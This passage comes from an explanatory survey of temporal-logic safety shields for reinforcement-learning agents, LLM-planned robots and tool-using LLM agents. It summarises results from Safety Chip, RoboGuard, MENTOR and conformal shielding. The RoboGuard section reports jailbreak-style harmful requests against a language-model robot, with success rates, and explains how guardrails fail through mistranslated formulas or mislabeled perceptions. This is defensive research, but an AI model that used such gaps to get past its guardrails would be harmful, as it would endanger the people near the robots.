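|---|---|---|---|
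| Reach one goal, then another | 100 | 98.8 | 0 |
| Reach two goals in any order | 92.5 | 92.5 | 0 |
| Reach a goal and always avoid a zone | 95 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Avoid a zone until the first goal, then reach another | 97.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit two goals in a loop and always avoid a zone | 82.5 | 0 | 0 |

The separate skills did well except on tasks that included a safety rule. Penalties and ending episodes early were not enough to keep the quadcopter out of the forbidden zone. When Manganaris and colleagues trained the agent to predict the sum of future costs, the more common method, instead of whether any violation would ever occur, average success on the safety tasks fell from 75% to 5%.

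Like a shield, the new method separates limits from goals, but it learns the limits from experience and so needs no model of the environment. However, the agent can break the rules while it learns, and the method is proven to converge only asymptotically and only in finite environments. In the loop task, about one run in six still failed after training.

### What rewards cannot express

Rewards can express much that a formula leaves out, but *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a designer cannot put everything into the reward either. It identifies three kinds of task that ordinary reward functions, which assign one number to each state and action, mostly cannot express.

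The first kind involves several objectives. Suppose a drone company wants the highest gain among policies with a crash risk of at most 0.1, and ranks policies above the limit by their risk alone. It has three routes:

| Route | Crash risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| River | 0.02 | 10 |
| Park | 0.10 | 12 |
| Towers | 0.12 | 100 |

The company prefers the park to the river and the river to the towers. Skalse and Abate prove that if any reward function reproduces such a ranking of policies, a weighted sum of the separate objectives does too. Here that sum is the gain minus *w* times the risk. Ranking the park above the river requires *w* to be below 25, but ranking the river above the towers requires it to be above 900. No weight meets both conditions, so no reward function expresses the company's preferences.

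Rewards of 10, 12 and 0 for the three routes do not capture the company's preferences once a policy can choose between routes at random. A policy that tosses a coin between the river and the towers has a risk of 0.07 and an expected gain of 55, so the company prefers it to the park, but these rewards give it an average of 5 and the park 12. Probabilistic shields are designed for tasks that combine a limit on risk with a reward for gain, and this result is a reason to keep the limit separate from the reward.

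The second kind of task involves caution about the return itself. Someone might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, but an ordinary agent takes the gamble because its expected return is 5.5. Economists model such caution by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, which makes the guaranteed 5 worth 2.2 and the gamble only 1.7. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, a new reward function can only rescale the original returns and add a constant, so it cannot replace them with their square roots. This is because a cautious agent's choice may depend on how much it has already earned, while an ordinary reward function always has a best policy that depends only on the current state.

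These results depend on how "expressing a task" is defined. Skalse and Abate require the reward function to rank all policies correctly. If it only had to make one desired policy the best, a suitable reward function would exist for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. They chose the stricter definition because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the rewards also have to rank the imperfect policies that training produces.

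The third kind of task, which they call modal, concerns what an agent could do. Their example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which here means that the delivery drone can always get back to base. The systems *S* and *T*, which showed that LTL cannot express this requirement, also show why a reward function cannot. Once the drone is out, it can get back only in *S*. Being out should therefore carry no penalty in *S* and a large one in *T*, but a reward function assigns it the same number in both.

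Skalse and Abate prove that for any single environment, some ordinary reward function expresses the task. The designer can penalize every state that lacks a label such as *return assured*. But computing the label requires knowing the environment's transitions in advance. They consider this contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in unknown environments. They still see good reasons to want such requirements. An agent trained in a simulator and then used in the real world is safer if it avoids states from which an accident is possible, not only accidents themselves, because the simulator may underestimate the danger.

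## Robots directed by language models: where the formula and its labels come from

In the examples so far, a designer wrote the formula by hand, and a simulator or simple sensor supplied the labels. But the owner of a robot that takes orders in plain language may state a rule as "do not harm anyone", and the robot may work in a building that no designer has seen. Software then has to produce both the formula and the labels, usually with the help of a language model.

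### Household rules and an expert's check

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, had a language model translate household rules into LTL. One rule requires the robot to switch on the coffee machine before it picks up a book:

¬*holding book* W *coffee machine on*

The operator W, "weak until", works like U but does not require the second part ever to become true, so the robot may leave both the book and the machine alone, and the rule is a safety property.

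An automaton that encodes all the rules tracks the robot's actions. When the language model planning for the robot proposes an action that would break a rule, the safety chip blocks the action and sends the model a new prompt that includes the reason, so that the model can plan again. Yang, Raman and colleagues tested this in simulated homes with 20 tasks and up to five rules per task. The table gives the percentage of runs that broke no rule and the percentage that completed the task.

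| Agent | Room rules: safe | Room rules: completed | Object rules: safe | Object rules: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the rules | 38 | 90 | 30 | 94 |
| Rules in the prompt | 56 | 100 | 56 | 100 |
| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 84 | 76 | 94 | 88 |
| Safety chip, formulas checked by experts | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 |

On a real robot with up to ten rules, the safety chip with checked formulas was again safe in every run, while putting the rules in the prompt was safe in only 34% of runs. But Yang, Raman and colleagues assume "perfect truth value functions and transition model", and in the simulated homes they took the labels directly from the simulator. The results therefore show that the automaton controls the planner reliably, but not how the robot would perform if it perceived its surroundings incorrectly.

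### From "do not harm anyone" to a rejected plan

An expert cannot check new formulas every time a robot enters a room. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present a system called RoboGuard that writes them while the robot works. They tested it on a small wheeled robot with a language model as its planner. The robot keeps a map of the regions it can drive to and the objects it has seen. RoboGuard works in four steps:

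1. **The rule.** Before the robot starts, the designer writes a few general rules in plain words, such as "do not harm anyone".
2. **The formula.** A second language model reads the rules, the map and the list of the robot's commands. It never sees the user's request, so a malicious user cannot talk it out of a rule. If the map shows a person in the region `ground_21`, it writes G ¬goto(ground_21). The atomic propositions are the commands the robot could carry out on this map. RoboGuard joins all the formulas with ∧.
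3. **The check.** The planner proposes a list of commands that begins with goto(ground_21). RoboGuard treats the list as a finite trace and runs it through an automaton for the formula. A plan passes if the automaton ends in an accepting state, and this one fails.
4. **The correction.** A plan that passes goes to the robot unchanged. If a plan fails, the algorithm returns the safety formula in its place. It does not search for the nearest safe plan, although the paper describes the method as following the proposed plan as far as safety allows.

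The main test used seven kinds of harmful request, each in ten wordings, on randomized maps of three places, for a total of 210 trials per attack method. With the strongest prompts prepared in advance, 92.3% of the harmful requests succeeded without RoboGuard and 2.3% succeeded with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attacker could read the map and the guard's formulas. RoboGuard blocked none of the harmless tasks. On the real robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests.

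Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the check always enforces the formulas it receives. They therefore trace the remaining failures to formulas that the second language model omitted or got wrong, for example because it did not recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. When they removed the model's step-by-step reasoning, the attack success rate in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

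### What "all paths" means for a checked plan

RoboGuard's automaton reads only one path, the planned one. The water tank's shield, by contrast, took into account every way the water could flow.

For G ¬goto(ground_21) this makes no difference, because the proposition is one of the robot's own commands, which the environment cannot issue. If the robot carries out only plans that have passed the check, the formula is true on every path. But the formula restricts only the robot's commands, and the goto command computes its own route across the map. A robot sent to a neighboring region could therefore drive through `ground_21` without violating the formula. Before the check, a designer could prevent this by replacing each command with the list of regions on its route.

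The environment's responses matter when a rule depends on what happens after a command. To keep the robot from blocking a doorway, RoboGuard's language model wrote

G(goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1))

The check rejects a plan that ends in the doorway and accepts one that continues to another region. But a robot whose plan passed may still get stuck in the doorway if someone parks a cart in front of it. In a safety game, the environment could make the move out of the doorway fail. The shield would therefore let the robot enter only if it could get out whatever happened, so the robot might never enter a doorway.

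RoboGuard makes up for some of this by checking again when the map changes. In one test, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no formula about them. When the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a formula that kept the robot from driving to where the person was. A check that starts when the danger appears may start too late for the robot to stop, as with the monitor in the car heading for a cliff.

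The safety chip has a similar limit. It allows an action if the automaton can still reach an accepting state afterwards, but the automaton contains no model of the house. A rule may require the robot to visit the television after it has been in the hallway. The chip would let the robot enter the hallway even if the door to the television room were locked, because the automaton still has a path on which the robot visits the television.

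A plan check therefore guarantees that the rules hold if everything goes as planned. A game's guarantee is much stronger because it covers every response in its model, but someone has to list those responses first.

### Every answer a tool can give

Listing the responses is easier for an agent that works with software tools, because each tool returns a limited range of results. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, build a game of this kind from a company's written procedures. In their example, an agent has to book a trip from Toronto to Chicago. It must check the distance before any booking, may not book a flight for less than 500 km, and must eventually complete a booking:

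- ¬(*book train* ∨ *book flight*) W *check distance*
- G(*under 500 km* → G ¬*book flight*)
- F(*train booked* ∨ *flight booked*)

In the game, the agent chooses a tool call and the environment determines its result. After the distance check, the agent may book only a train if the distance is under 500 km, and otherwise it may also book a flight. At every point in the game, an algorithm marks which calls are unsafe and which make progress, using the method behind the STARs shield described in the delivery drone section.

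In the example, the agent tries twice to make a booking. The shield, MENTOR, blocks both attempts and advises the agent to check the distance. The tool reports 700 km, and the agent tries to book a business-class flight. The company allows business class only for urgent trips when no economy seat is left. A separate solver checks such conditions, because the details of a call can be any text or number. The solver suggests economy class. Once the agent has a confirmed economy booking, MENTOR lets it finish.

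MENTOR cannot guarantee a booking, since every seat may be taken. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues therefore describe a call as safe if at least one complete run that follows the rules is still possible after it. This is a weaker condition than having a strategy that works whatever the calls return. MENTOR also lets the agent stop with a duty unfulfilled once it reaches a preset number of calls.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that two small commercial models completed in line with the rules in all of five attempts.

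| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

MENTOR improved every result, although the smallest gain was within the margin of error. Weaker models sometimes gained far more, as when the open model Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76% on a banking benchmark. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues found that rival guards often blocked a call without suggesting an alternative, so agents kept repeating the call.

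Even with MENTOR, the two commercial models failed at least one of five attempts on 23% to 74% of the tasks. The shield also relies on a language model to turn each tool's answer into a label. If this model labels "480 km" as "500 km or more", the game moves to the wrong branch, and the shield allows a flight that the company forbids.

### When the formula does not match the rule

A translation can be valid LTL but use the wrong propositions. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that GPT-4o produced a formula true of exactly the same traces as the correct one for 8.3% of requirements without examples and 14.7% with five examples. The paper's own system reached 27.8%. The general-purpose models usually failed because they used the wrong proposition names or invented new ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do much better. Translation is much easier when the model is given the right propositions,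 and *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) warns that tests of this easier task overestimate how well a complete system will perform.

RoboGuard's published examples contain an error of this type. The map has a region called `construction_area_1`, but for the rule about hazardous places the language model wrote G ¬goto(construction_1). No command has that name, so every plan satisfies the formula and it blocks nothing. A person was also standing in the construction area, and the language model used the correct name in the formula for the rule against harming people. A simple program could catch this kind of error by comparing every name in a formula with the map.

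Such a program would miss a subtler fault in the doorway formula. In the language model's explanation, the robot must leave the doorway "immediately", but F sets no deadline. The formula G(goto(doorway_1) → X ¬goto(doorway_1)) would require the next command to be different.

MENTOR tests its formulas before use. One language model translates the manual into formulas, and another writes sample runs and labels each as allowed or forbidden. A program then checks whether the formulas match the labels, and the models revise the formulas or the labelled runs, whichever are wrong. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues say that agreement is some evidence that a translation is correct, but not proof. They also found that the method needs a strong language model.

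A formula can be too broad as well as too narrow. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded tool calls against rules in a richer temporal logic. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), their generic rules raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs, so a shield that enforced them would interrupt a large share of ordinary work.

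### When the labels do not match the world

Suppose a hospital robot has the correct formula

G(*person ahead* → ¬*drive*)

and a vision system that supplies the label *person ahead*. At step 2, a nurse kneels in front of the robot to pick something up, and the vision system takes the nurse for a chair.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is ahead | no | no | yes |
| Label *person ahead* | no | no | no |
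| Robot drives | yes | yes | yes |
| Formula's inner part, on the labels | true | true | true |
| Formula's inner part, in the world | true | true | false |

The shield does not intervene, because the formula holds on all the labels it has received. Its proof of correctness is still valid, but it covers only the trace of labels. The formula holds in the world only if the labels it depends on are correct.

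If a vision system is right 99.9% of the time, makes one reading per second and errs independently each time, it will have about a 97% chance of making at least one error in an hour. Most errors may be harmless, but a shield that relies on every label being right cannot give an absolute guarantee for that hour.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) lets the vision system report a set of possible states instead of a single state. A statistical method called conformal prediction uses images with known states to work out how large these sets have to be. For new images of the same kind, the set then contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, where the designer chooses α. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

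The test case is an airplane that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. Suppose the camera image fits two positions, slightly left of the center line and far left of it. In the first position the airplane may go straight or turn right, and in the second it may only turn right, so the shield allows only the right turn. If the image also fits a position far to the right, where the airplane must turn left, no action is allowed in all three positions, and a human has to take over.

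In the taxiing study, this shield lowered the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with a shield that assumed perfect vision. The probability 1 − α applies only if new images come from the same distribution as the images used to set up the method. Fog can change that distribution, and so can the shield itself, because it affects where the airplane goes.

A hazard missing from the model is harder to deal with than a mislabeled one, because it has no label at all. If RoboGuard's map has no entry for an open stairwell, the language model writes no formula about it. Ravichandran and colleagues list an accurate map among the system's requirements. The tank's shield had the same weakness when the pump delivered more water than the shield's model allowed. Learned probability ranges do not help if the model omits an outcome.

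### Formulas with numbers in them

Robots measure distances and speeds, so their rules often need numbers. As mentioned for the water tank, LTL modulo theories allows numerical conditions, such as *x* < 10, in a formula. In an example from *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, the environment picks a whole number *x* at each step and the agent answers with a whole number *y*:

G((*x* < 10 → X(*y* > 9)) ∧ (*x* ≥ 10 → *y* ≤ *x*))

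If *x* is below 10 at one step, *y* must be above 9 at the next. Whenever *x* is at least 10, *y* must not exceed *x*. Suppose *x* was 5 at the last step and is 10 now, and the agent proposes 11 for *y*. Both rules apply, so *y* must be above 9 and at most 10, and the shield replaces 11 with 10.

To build the shield, an algorithm replaces the three comparisons *x* < 10, *y* > 9 and *y* ≤ *x* with ordinary propositions and adds a formula that specifies which combinations of truth values are possible. For example, when *x* is 5, no *y* can be both above 9 and at most *x*. Without this formula, the agent could win the game by choosing combinations that no number satisfies. The game is finite even though there are infinitely many numbers, because only the truth values of the comparisons matter. While the agent runs, a solver finds a number that satisfies the chosen combination, and it can pick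 the one closest to the agent's proposal.

On 13 specifications from earlier work, the shield averaged 0.157 milliseconds per output, compared with 0.557 for the earlier method. It also handles kinds of arithmetic that the earlier method could not. However, the labels still depend on measurements, and the formula requires a correct description of how the numbers change.

### Running the shield only where the agent needs it

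Checking many numerical rules at every step can slow a robot down. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) switches the shield off where the agent can be proved to act safely without it. The researchers first trained more than 250 neural-network agents to reach a target in a simple two-dimensional world without hitting obstacles. The five best had no collisions in 100 random trials, but formal verification, which examines all possible inputs to a network, found that each of the five would act unsafely on some inputs.

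The method divides the possible inputs into regions. A fast sampling program picks out the regions that look safe, and a slower verification program then either proves each one safe or reclassifies it as unsafe. The shield runs only in regions not proven safe. The table shows how much the shield slowed the agents down.

| Task | Slowdown with the shield always on | Slowdown with the guided shield | Share of steps with the guided shield on |
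|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional world | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times | 29% to 45% |
| Robot navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times | 1% to 62% |

Corsi and colleagues skipped the verification program for the navigation task to save time. The guarantee for that task rests on the sampling, so it is only probabilistic.

### Proving that a safe action always exists

A shield that works with numbers may reach a point where no action satisfies all its rules. Ordinary LTL shields avoid this because they keep the agent inside the winning region. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) prove the same property for a robot with continuous movements in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Before the robot starts, an algorithm checks that, for every possible sensor reading and every state of the shield's memory, some action satisfies the rules. This check might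 never finish for LTL modulo theories in general, but it always does if the designer can calculate the relevant part of the next state from the current state and the action.

The robot uses a lidar, which measures the distance to obstacles in a fixed set of directions. One group of rules prevents collisions, and another forbids the robot to repeat a recent action in the same place, so that it does not move back and forth forever. With a memory of 100 steps and only three kinds of action, the robot ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test runs. With 30 kinds of action, this never happened in 500 runs, but the algorithm found that it still could, because the robot might use up all 30 actions in one place.

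With a configuration that passed the check, the shield reduced collisions from 3% of runs to none for two well-trained agents. Kim and colleagues also tested an agent without lidar data, which the shield still received. Without the shield, this agent collided in 78% of runs and reached its target in 22%. When the shield enforced only the collision rules, the agent never collided and reached its target in 40%. When the shield also enforced the rule against repetition and substituted the safe action closest to the agent's choice, the agent succeeded in 69%.

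In that last setting, however, about 1% of runs ended in a collision, even though the shield always had an action that satisfied its rules. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to the robot's limited view of its surroundings and say that more lidar beams would prevent them. An obstacle between two beams does not change any of the distances the shield reads.
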